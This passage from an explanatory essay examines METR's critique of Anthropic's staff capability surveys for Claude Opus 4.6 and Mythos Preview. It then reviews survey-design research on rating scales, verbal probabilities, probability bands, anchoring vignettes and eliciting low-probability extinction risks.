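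One of the five never put the probability under 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR considered the published "none of the participants" sentence inaccurate, and proposed reporting that one participant had not directly answered while the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It dropped the objection from its second version because it expected Anthropic to clarify this in the risk report.

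### How much sixteen answers can show

Suppose that a share p of all Anthropic's technical staff thought the probability was over 50%. The chance that 16 people chosen at random would include none of them is (1 − p)¹⁶. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

Even if all 16 answers really were noes, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. That 17% limit depends heavily on how one counts the five people Anthropic contacted.

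| How to count the five | Disagreeing | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| All five changed their answer to no | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leave out the one who never answered directly | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Count that person as still disagreeing | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Keep all five first answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |

All of these limits assume a random sample, whereas Anthropic chose people from particular channels and roles. The company had a reason for this choice, but if heavy users tend to think more highly of a model, a sample with fewer of them will contain fewer yes answers. The formula also treats the 16 opinions as independent. Colleagues talk to each other about a new model, and 16 people who have all heard the same story provide less information than 16 who formed their views separately. Some of the 16 had also used earlier versions of the model rather than the final one.

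The limit also applies only to what staff think, and a unanimous staff can be wrong. METR raised this point about calibration. Its randomised trial of how much AI tools speed up software developers had made it sceptical of survey answers about AI's effects on people's work, especially when respondents who had not spent much time with a model judged the best it could do with better scaffolding. The survey question required that judgement. Polling more people would tighten the limit but would not help with this problem.

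### Why METR still agreed

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. With only the evidence in the risk report, it would probably have disagreed, and it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues as critical. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

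METR finished its review on 27 April, close to the end of the three months that the survey question covered. It could therefore look at much of what had happened, which Anthropic could not do in February. METR had to rely on other evidence to learn that the survey's answer was probably right. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave Anthropic a veto over publication, though the company made no redactions.

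### Later surveys and METR's recommendations

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, on 7 April, while METR's review was still under way. This time it surveyed 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that "those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not hold that dialogue.

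Publishing the answers without a follow-up was an improvement because readers could see what people had said before anyone questioned them, and could compare first answers for the two models. Five of 16 people thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months or already did, and five of 18 put the chance for Mythos Preview at 50% or more. The questions were worded slightly differently, and samples this small could hide a large change. Still, if such answers tracked capability closely, one would expect a clear rise after what Anthropic called a striking leap. Staff may have judged the newer model by a higher standard because they had grown used to the previous one's abilities.

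By the time Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, the survey was no longer the main basis for the decision. Anthropic had adopted a third version of its policy, with a new threshold of AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It wrote that its main reason for thinking Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold was a qualitative judgement by one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic conceded that, for this judgement, it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". A judgement like this avoids the problem of coarse answer options but gives outsiders even less to check than a survey does.

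Anthropic also investigated early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found the contributions smaller than first thought. It acknowledged that investigating only positive claims introduced some selection bias. The February follow-up had the same problem.

METR recommended that future surveys add a lower answer option or allow any percentage, ask more people, use neutral wording, and describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long. The Mythos Preview survey had two more respondents than the previous one. Anthropic did not publish the survey's wording, say how long participants had used the model, or break down the answers below 50%. But METR had sent only a draft list of disagreements before the Mythos Preview system card appeared, so the survey is little evidence of whether Anthropic accepted the advice.

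METR had also advised Anthropic to report other evidence that might show a change earlier, such as how efficient its algorithms were becoming. Anthropic moved in this direction with Mythos Preview, finding that the recent rate of improvement across hundreds of benchmarks was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the two periods. It attributed the acceleration to human research, based partly on interviews with the people responsible.

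A numerical answer can still be coarse. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. "Less than two" covers both 1.1 and 1.97, just as "under 50%" covers both 1% and 45%. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

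METR still used staff opinion in its own work at Anthropic that autumn. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied employee surveys alongside internal performance data, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results between 1.1 and 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It interviewed about as many people as took part in the February survey, but it could compare its interviewees' answers with measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have less to judge by.

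## Choosing between ratings, words and numbers

The lowest box on Anthropic's form covered every probability under 50%. The designer of a new form could ask for a rating of agreement or concern, a word such as "unlikely", a band of probabilities, or a percentage written in a blank box. In the hypothetical example below, two engineers answer in each of these four formats. One believes there is a 1% chance that a model will contribute to a deadly attack within three years, and the other believes the chance is 30%.

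| Format | Engineer who believes 1% | Engineer who believes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the model will contribute to an attack | Disagree | Disagree |
| Words | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Bands with limits at 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% | Under 10% | 10–40% |
| Any percentage | 1% | 30% |

The two engineers' answers differ only when they choose a percentage band or write a percentage in the blank box. But the bands can influence people's answers, and people who write their own percentage often round it, or write 50 when they have no idea.

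### What a concern rating leaves out

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". For AI spreading false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% did so for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

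A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these reasons. Suppose a respondent rates each scenario by multiplying its probability by its harm. A 90% chance of 10 units of harm and a 1% chance of 900 units both come to 9, so the two scenarios get the same rating, although a company would prepare for them very differently. Asking about likelihood and severity separately takes two questions per scenario but shows which one worries the respondent.

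Agreement ratings have a similar problem when the statement contains a vague word. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Like "unlikely", "plausible" has no fixed probability, so the 36% is not an estimate of the risk.

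Ratings suit questions that have no true probability, such as how much priority a danger deserves or whether staff trust the review process. Even then, the share of people who agree depends heavily on the form of the question.

### How many categories, and which to label

For *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* (2010), Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert randomly gave 1,207 Dutch-speaking men on a Belgian internet panel one of eight versions of a questionnaire. The rating scales had four, five, six or seven categories, with labels either on every category or only on the two ends. The table shows the percentage who agreed with "I would like to try this product".

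| Categories | Labels on the ends only | Labels on every category |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.3% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 38.6% |
| 6 | 44.2% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 27.3% | 42.7% |

A company could report that a quarter of people wanted the product or that three fifths did, depending on the format of the rating scale. Scales with four or six categories have no midpoint, so people without a view had to take a side, and many of them agreed. Labelling every category also raised agreement.

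Weijters and colleagues calculated each person's response styles from 21 statements on unrelated subjects in the questionnaire. Extreme responding fell when they labelled every category, added a midpoint or offered more degrees of agreement. Labelling every category and adding a midpoint each increased agreement relative to disagreement. A midpoint can do this while lowering the share who agree, as in the table, because it also draws people away from disagreeing.

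People were also least likely to agree with both or disagree with both of two opposed statements on a five-category scale with every category labelled. On average, 10.5% did so, compared with 61.8% on the four-category version. These answers are not necessarily contradictory, because most of these people disagreed with both statements, and someone who is indifferent to a brand can sensibly reject both "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand".

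For surveys that report percentages of agreement, Weijters and colleagues recommend labelling every category and offering five categories, or seven for respondents who are used to questionnaires, such as students. When the aim is to relate answers to each other, they recommend labelling only the ends. They base the advice about end labels on a second experiment, in which 226 British adults rated how much they liked various activities and gave the percentage chance that they would do each one within two weeks. On average, the ratings explained 47% of the variation in those percentages when only the ends had labels, and 36% when every category had one. Weijters and colleagues call this result preliminary. Their main finding is more secure, and it means that a company that changes its scale between surveys can't compare the share of staff who agree this year with last year's share.

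### What people mean by "unlikely"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to show how readers can miss a probability that the writers had agreed on but expressed in words.

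Climate scientists tried to prevent such misunderstandings by defining their words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "unlikely" for probabilities under 33% and "very unlikely" for those under 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the wording was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could also look up the definitions, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside each word in the sentence. The table compares the volunteers who saw numbers in the sentence with those who did not.

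| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reading, words only in the sentence | Median reading, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the median reader did not distinguish "very unlikely" from "unlikely", and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table of definitions helped only a little. The results for the two "unlikely" phrases probably exaggerate the problem, because three of the six sentences that used them contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue". A reader who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number.

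The pattern holds elsewhere, however. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) extended the research to 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses, and people in every sample read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

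These volunteers interpreted other people's words. In a survey, an engineer has to choose a word for a belief, and the safety team then has to turn that word back into a number. If the engineer ticks "unlikely" to mean 1% and the team reads it as 33%, the team's estimate is 33 times what the engineer believes.

The same person may describe a risk with a word and a number that don't match. In *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, an online experiment about antibody tests, respondents described their future risk of infection with a category and then with a percentage. The median percentage among those who had chosen "no risk" was 12.5%. Some may have meant "no risk worth worrying about", and others may have set the percentage slider higher than they intended.

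People prefer words because they seem more natural and because a precise number can suggest more knowledge than the speaker has. Budescu therefore recommends keeping the words but always printing a numerical range beside them, with ranges that don't overlap. Under the IPCC's definitions, 5% is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which would make a survey answer ambiguous. Budescu also wants the limits to follow ordinary usage, but a survey about catastrophic risks should depart from this advice because it needs several bands below 10%, and most people's natural range for "very unlikely" is even wider than the IPCC's.

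Some questions in the AI Impacts survey paired words with numbers, offering options such as "unlikely (10–40%)". The lowest option, "very unlikely (<10%)", is adequate for asking whether AI systems will explain their decisions but too wide for estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

### How bands lose information and shift answers

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost by grouping percentage forecasts into bands. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world events, in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They divided the scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the middle of its band and recalculated the Brier scores, for which lower is better. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question. The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

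| Bands | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, with narrow bands at the ends | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 7 equal | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 equal | 3.6% | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 equal | 9.9% | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Wide bands reduce accuracy most for the best forecasters. A well-calibrated estimate q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), the lowest possible, and replacing it with a band's midpoint p adds (p − q)². For an event with a 2% chance, the lowest expected score is about 0.02. Two equal bands would replace the 2% with 25%, which adds 0.23², or about 0.05, and raises the score to more than three times the lowest.

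Seven bands were nearly as good as exact percentages for most forecasters, as long as the end bands were narrow. A designer can use bands without losing much if the narrow ones cover the range where most answers will fall. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The forecasts were made only 76 days ahead on average, so the results may not apply to estimates about the next decade.

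Bands can also change what people report, especially when respondents have to divide 100% among several outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people's answers tend towards equal shares across the listed outcomes. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

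*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a psychological model in which a stated probability mixes the person's belief with an equal share for each possible outcome. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 2% chance that an AI model will contribute to at least one death next year. On a yes-or-no question the equal share is 50%, so an engineer who gives it a weight of one tenth would state a probability of 6.8%.

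| Outcomes on the form | Equal share for outcomes with deaths | Reported chance of a death |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths; one or more deaths | 50% | 6.8% |
| No deaths; 1–9 deaths; 10–99 deaths; 100 or more deaths | 75% | 9.3% |
| No incident; incident without injuries; injuries but no deaths; one or more deaths | 25% | 4.3% |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. Listing the deaths in more detail more than doubles the reported risk compared with listing the harmless outcomes in more detail. This can happen unintentionally, because a team worried about mass casualties will tend to divide up the deadly outcomes, and a team that handles minor incidents will tend to divide up the minor ones. Using the same list in every survey makes the results comparable, but doesn't show which list gives the right level of risk.

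### Fifty-fifty and round numbers

When respondents write a number in a blank box instead of choosing a band, they still group their answers by rounding. In the tournament data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were multiples of five. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, describes the same clustering in survey answers and warns against taking heavily rounded answers at face value. An engineer who rounds to the nearest five reports a belief of 2% as 0% and a belief of 3% as 5%, so a one-point difference in belief can decide whether the answer looks like no risk or a serious one.

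Surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, have received a surprising number of 50% answers. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) concluded in *Fifty-fifty=50%?* that some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. The excess appeared when people had to supply their own number, but not when the form listed the possible answers.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, tested ways to reduce uninformative answers of 50% in a representative Dutch sample. They randomly gave people a blank box, a line marked from 0% to 100%, or the same line with a magnifier that appeared after a click. Both lines reduced answers of 50%, and also of 0% and 100%, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. Answers on the lines also seemed to predict health behaviour and outcomes slightly better. Engineers are comfortable with numbers,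 so they would probably write fewer uninformative 50s than the public. But even one matters in a survey of 16 people. If 15 people write 1% and one writes 50%, the average is about 4%.

A survey could offer a "don't know" option. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reviews the research and finds no agreement on whether this option affects data quality. Many researchers think it produces less complete and less informative answers. *Dismissing “don’t know” responses to perceived risk survey items* argues that some people really don't know their risk and that researchers lose information by not letting them say so. In staff surveys, a "don't know" from someone who works on a dangerous capability is worth recording, but the option also lets anyone nervous about answering easily avoid the question.

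Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for a probability and then whether it was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. A safety team could use this compromise between numbers and words, and report its results with and without the people who said they did not know. It would not have to correct for excess answers of 50% afterwards, as Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) tried to do in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* by redistributing them. Deleting every 50% answer would be wrong because some people really mean it.

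### Pulling 1% towards the middle

How much a pull to the middle distorts an answer depends on the scale on which it happens. On the percentage scale, the pull described earlier, a tenth of the way to 50%, turned a belief of 1% into 5.9%. The alternative is the log-odds scale, which converts a probability p into

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, 50% becomes 0 and 1% becomes −4.60. Moving −4.60 a tenth of the way to 0 gives −4.14, which converts back to about 1.6%. The table applies the same proportional shift to other beliefs.

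| Belief | Reported after a pull on the percentage scale | Reported after a pull on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 12.2% |
| 40% | 41% | 41% |

The choice of scale hardly matters for a belief of 40%. But on the percentage scale, a belief of 0.1% looks almost the same as one of 1%, and nobody can report less than 5%.

Now suppose that no one drifts, but one respondent in ten writes 50% to mean "no idea" while the other nine write 1%. The mean is again 5.9%, so if a company publishes only the mean, readers can't tell whether everyone drifted or one person in ten wrote 50%. The median is 5.9% in the first case and 1% in the second. In the second case, averaging the log-odds of the ten answers and converting back gives about 1.6%.

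The pull of one tenth and the one respondent in ten are invented for illustration, and none of the experiments above measured the drift in engineers' estimates of catastrophe. The example still supports reporting the median, because a few stray 50s barely move it. In the AI Impacts survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. However, the median can't correct a drift that everyone shares, and it hides a minority who really believe the risk is 50%. Publishing every answer alongside the median keeps that minority visible.

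The arithmetic is also a reason to use a logarithmic scale for rare events, with equal spacing between, say, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Respondents can then see the difference between 0.1% and 1%, which takes up less than a hundredth of an ordinary line. But answers can be pulled towards the middle of this scale too, which is about 0.3% on a line from 0.001% to 100%. A pull of one tenth of the distance would barely change a belief of 1%, to 0.9%, but would cut a belief of 30% to 19%. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of the likely answers before choosing the scale. A logarithmic scale suits a question about a catastrophe that most staff consider remote, and an ordinary percentage scale suits a question such as Anthropic's, where the decision depended on whether the probability was above 50%. A logarithmic scale also can't include 0%, so its lowest option has to be something like "less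 than 0.001%".

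## Giving respondents reference points

An engineer asked for a numerical estimate of a remote risk may have nothing to compare it with. The survey form can supply a comparison. Researchers use "anchor" for several ways of doing this, and psychologists also use it for a bias, so the meanings need separating.

A descriptive scale anchor is a label on a point of the scale, such as "as likely as not" beside 50%. An anchoring vignette is a short fixed description that every respondent rates, which lets researchers put respondents' other ratings on a common scale. Anchoring bias is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was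 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Designers use labels and vignettes to make answers comparable, but both can bias the answers that follow.

### Labels on the percentage scale

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained the percentage scale before asking for forecasts. Respondents read that 100% means certain, 50% means equally likely as unlikely, and 0% means the event will certainly never occur. The only guidance for values between 0% and 50% was that the event is more likely not to occur than to occur.

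These labels may stop some people from writing 50% to mean "no idea", but they don't help with a rare catastrophe, because 45% and 0.001% get the same description. The label on zero could even raise answers, because an engineer who believes a risk is one in a million can't honestly choose "never". If the engineer thinks in whole percentages, the next answer up is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher than the risk they believe in.

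A scale can also have labels along its whole length. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes one with numbers and words side by side, for experts who had to give many probabilities in little time. In one question, experts judged how likely a tumour was to have grown to a certain depth, given that it was polyp-shaped and under 5 cm long. The question was about likelihood rather than frequency because experts struggle to think in frequencies about a rare combination of features. Questions about an AI catastrophe are harder still, since there are no past cases to count.

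In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) accept that labels help but say they are often not enough, because people interpret the labels differently too. They imagine a survey that asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children. In a country where people die young, "elderly" might start at 40, so the same answer would mean different ages in different countries.

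### How anchoring vignettes work

King and colleagues quote a real example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools and hospitals, has one of the lowest rates. Someone who trusted the self-reports would conclude that Bihar was healthier than Kerala.

King and colleagues decided to measure such differences in standards, since decades of careful question-writing had not removed them. Respondents first rate themselves, then answer the same question, with the same answer categories, about usually five to seven invented people, described in random order. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two respondents rate an invented person differently, it should be because they use the scale differently.

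They tested this with a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The five invented people all lack clean drinking water. They range from Alison, whose neighbours are about to vote in a candidate who has promised to fix the problem, to Moses, who can't vote and "suffers in silence". The survey covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out in a free election. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses.

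The correction needs no statistics. In an invented example, a company asks its staff to rate how serious a cyber risk a model poses, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme). They rate the company's new model and then the models in two fixed incident descriptions. In the first, a chatbot guides a user through breaking into a neighbour's home router, and its developer closes the account the next day. In the second, a coding agent helps criminals shut down a regional hospital network for a week. Two engineers, Marta and Owen, answer as follows.

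| Model | Marta | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| The company's new model | 3 | 3 |
| The model in the router incident | 2 | 4 |
| The model in the hospital incident | 4 | 5 |
| **Recoded rating of the new model** | **3** | **1** |

If y is a person's rating of the new model, z₁ the rating for the router incident and z₂ the rating for the hospital incident, the recoded rating is

- 1 if y < z₁
- 2 if y = z₁
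- 3 if z₁ < y < z₂
- 4 if y = z₂
- 5 if y > z₂

Marta and Owen both ticked "moderate", but Marta thinks the new model is riskier than the one that helped with the router, and Owen thinks it is less risky. Owen's "moderate" stands for less risk than Marta's "low", yet an ordinary survey would record the two as agreeing.

Each added vignette creates two more codes, so five vignettes give eleven. Some answers fit more than one code. For example, a third engineer who rates the new model and both incidents 4 could belong in code 2, 3 or 4. King and colleagues treat people who rank the vignettes in an unexpected order as if they had given tied ratings. Ties become common with many vignettes and few answer categories. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* provides methods for choosing the most informative vignettes.

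King and colleagues tried asking respondents which vignette came closest to their own case, which could save time, but it worked less well than having them rate each one, partly because people had trouble keeping all the descriptions in mind at once. They also offer a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only some respondents. It estimates where each kind of person draws the lines between categories, so it suits national surveys better than a survey of 16 engineers.

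### When the two assumptions fail

The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that each person uses the categories the same way for the vignettes as for the question of interest. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each vignette the same way, apart from random error.

King and colleagues say that consistency would fail in the political survey if people who feel inferior to the invented characters held themselves to a higher standard before claiming "a lot of say". At an AI company, staff might judge other developers' models more harshly than their own. Suppose Owen would have rated the new model 5 if a competitor had built it. The correct code would be 4, but the method gives 1, so Owen's loyalty looks like a difference in how Owen uses the scale. Anchoring vignettes therefore don't remove socially desirable responding, and can disguise it. King and colleagues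 advise writing vignettes so that respondents imagine someone like themselves in every way except the one described. For a staff survey, this suggests setting the incidents at the respondents' own company.

Equivalence would fail if a security engineer read the router incident as being about quick containment while a researcher read it as being about a model willing to help a burglar. If staff disagree about which incident is worse, they are probably reading the descriptions differently. Agreement on the order is weaker evidence that they read them the same way, since people can rank two incidents in the same order and still disagree about how far apart they are.

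King and colleagues had no independent measure of how much political say their respondents had. They judged the correction by whether it matched what everyone knew about China and Mexico, which is persuasive because the two political systems were so different. A correction that moved one engineer slightly above another would have no such support. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, notes that researchers can sometimes check survey answers against an outside standard, such as public voting records or medical tests, but a safety team asking about a new model usually has no equivalent.

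The recoded ratings also provide only a ranking. Marta's 3 places the new model between a router break-in and a hospital shutdown, but a safety team can't tell from it whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 10%.

### Reference events

To get from an order to a probability, the fixed examples need known probabilities of their own. A reference event is an event of known frequency that a survey shows for comparison. A survey can also ask respondents to estimate such events, and use their errors to correct the estimate that matters. King and colleagues explain their statistical model with a simplified formula that could do this:

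position = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

We can correct a respondent's estimate using their estimates for two events whose chances are known. Suppose that one event has a known chance of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. An engineer estimates them at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1 in 200. Measured in factors of ten, 1 in 200 is 30% of the way from the engineer's first estimate to the second. The corrected estimate is the point 30% of the way between the known chances, which is 1 in 800.

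King and colleagues did not try this on probabilities, and it depends heavily on response consistency. People may underestimate how rare lightning deaths are for reasons unrelated to how they think about AI, such as news coverage. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and collect better forecasts, discussed the problem in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger thought questions about lightning deaths and human extinction are similar in that most people are unsure of both answers. But only lightning deaths have a past rate. Karger suggested working up through questions in between, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now.

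The more common approach is to show respondents the reference events with their probabilities. Karger demonstrated it on interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger then said the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer was around 1 in 50,000. Anchoring bias alone would have moved the guess towards 1 in 300,000, but Rodriguez went well past that, so the comparison seems to have prompted some useful thinking. This was one person answering one question, though, and Karger did not know whether the method helps on average.

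The probability given for a reference event also has to cover the same period as the question. The figure of 1 in 300,000 is for a whole lifetime. Spread evenly over 80 years, it comes to about 1 in 8 million for any three years, which is the figure an engineer would need when estimating a risk over the next three years.

### A 750,000-fold gap

FRI learned how much the form of a question can matter when it ran a tournament on the risk of human extinction in 2022. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with FRI, describes the graduates as largely from the UK and the US.

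The graduates first gave their answers as percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey, FRI gave people from the same sample ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to state the risk as a "1-in-X" chance.

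| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The same group of people gave both a 5% chance of extinction and a 1 in 15 million chance. In a world of 8 billion people, the first amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 530. A government could reasonably treat the first as its most urgent problem and ignore the second.

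The medians don't show how many people changed their minds. If a tenth of the respondents had still answered 5% in the follow-up, the mean would have been at least 0.5%, or 75,000 times the median.

### Inflated percentages or deflated odds

One explanation is that the percentage question inflated the first answers. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* cites ample evidence that people's estimates are too sensitive to rare events, including a study in which people estimated how often various causes of death occur. Karger thinks people giving a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. For example, Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

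The inflation could be very large. If a tenth of each answer comes from the 50% midpoint, as in the earlier example, someone who believes the risk is 1 in 15 million would answer 5%, the same as the graduates' median. The match is a coincidence, since the one-tenth figure was invented, but a modest pull to the middle could account for the whole gap.

Alternatively, the examples may have lowered the second answers. Most people never think about events as rare as one in ten million, and a list that includes them suggests that such numbers are suitable answers. In research on the Unlikelihood Effect, people also judged an outcome less likely after learning the low probability of each route to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the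 effect. A small group can't explain FRI's result, because a median of 1 in 15 million means that at least half the respondents gave an answer that low or lower.

A further follow-up by FRI supports the second explanation. When FRI removed the lowest-probability examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, although anyone who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million could still have written that. Karger suggested that these people were either badly calibrated or only trying to convey that the risk was very low, but in both cases the list determined their number. Karger did not give the new median or say how many people did this, so we can't tell from the follow-up how much of the gap came from the examples.

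Both explanations are probably partly right. Someone who thinks an outcome is "possible, but very unlikely" and has no number in mind can write 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on the other without feeling any contradiction. Neither figure would then be the person's real belief, nor would their average.

### Separating the two explanations

When FRI asked the same people a second time, it also changed the answer format and added the examples. Any of these could have lowered the answers. To separate their effects, a researcher would randomly assign people to the six versions of the question below. FRI's two main surveys covered only two of them.

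| Answer format | No examples | Common events only, down to 1 in 100 | Events down to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | FRI's first survey | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1 in X | Not covered | Not covered | FRI's follow-up |

If the 1-in-X format alone lowers respondents' answers, answers in that format should be lower even when respondents see no examples. If the examples lower the answers, people who see only common events should give much higher answers than people who see rare ones, whichever format they use.

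This experiment would show what changes the answers, but not which answers are closer to the truth. To test accuracy, the researcher needs to ask about rare events with known rates, such as deaths from stings, and leave those events off the list of examples. If people estimate the sting risk at 1% on the percentage form and at 1 in 60,000 after seeing examples, the examples help. If they answer 1 in 5 million after seeing them, the examples make estimates too low.

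Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate estimates of unlikely events than others. Karger didn't say which, and was unsure that the finding would last. Karger expected examples from across the range of probabilities to help, because people get little practice with rare events in everyday life.

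Some designs avoid examples. A comment on an online forum, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests asking people first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. Respondents don't need to know the odds of a lightning strike, but the list still needs a lowest range, and the people who chose the lowest number on FRI's list might well choose it.

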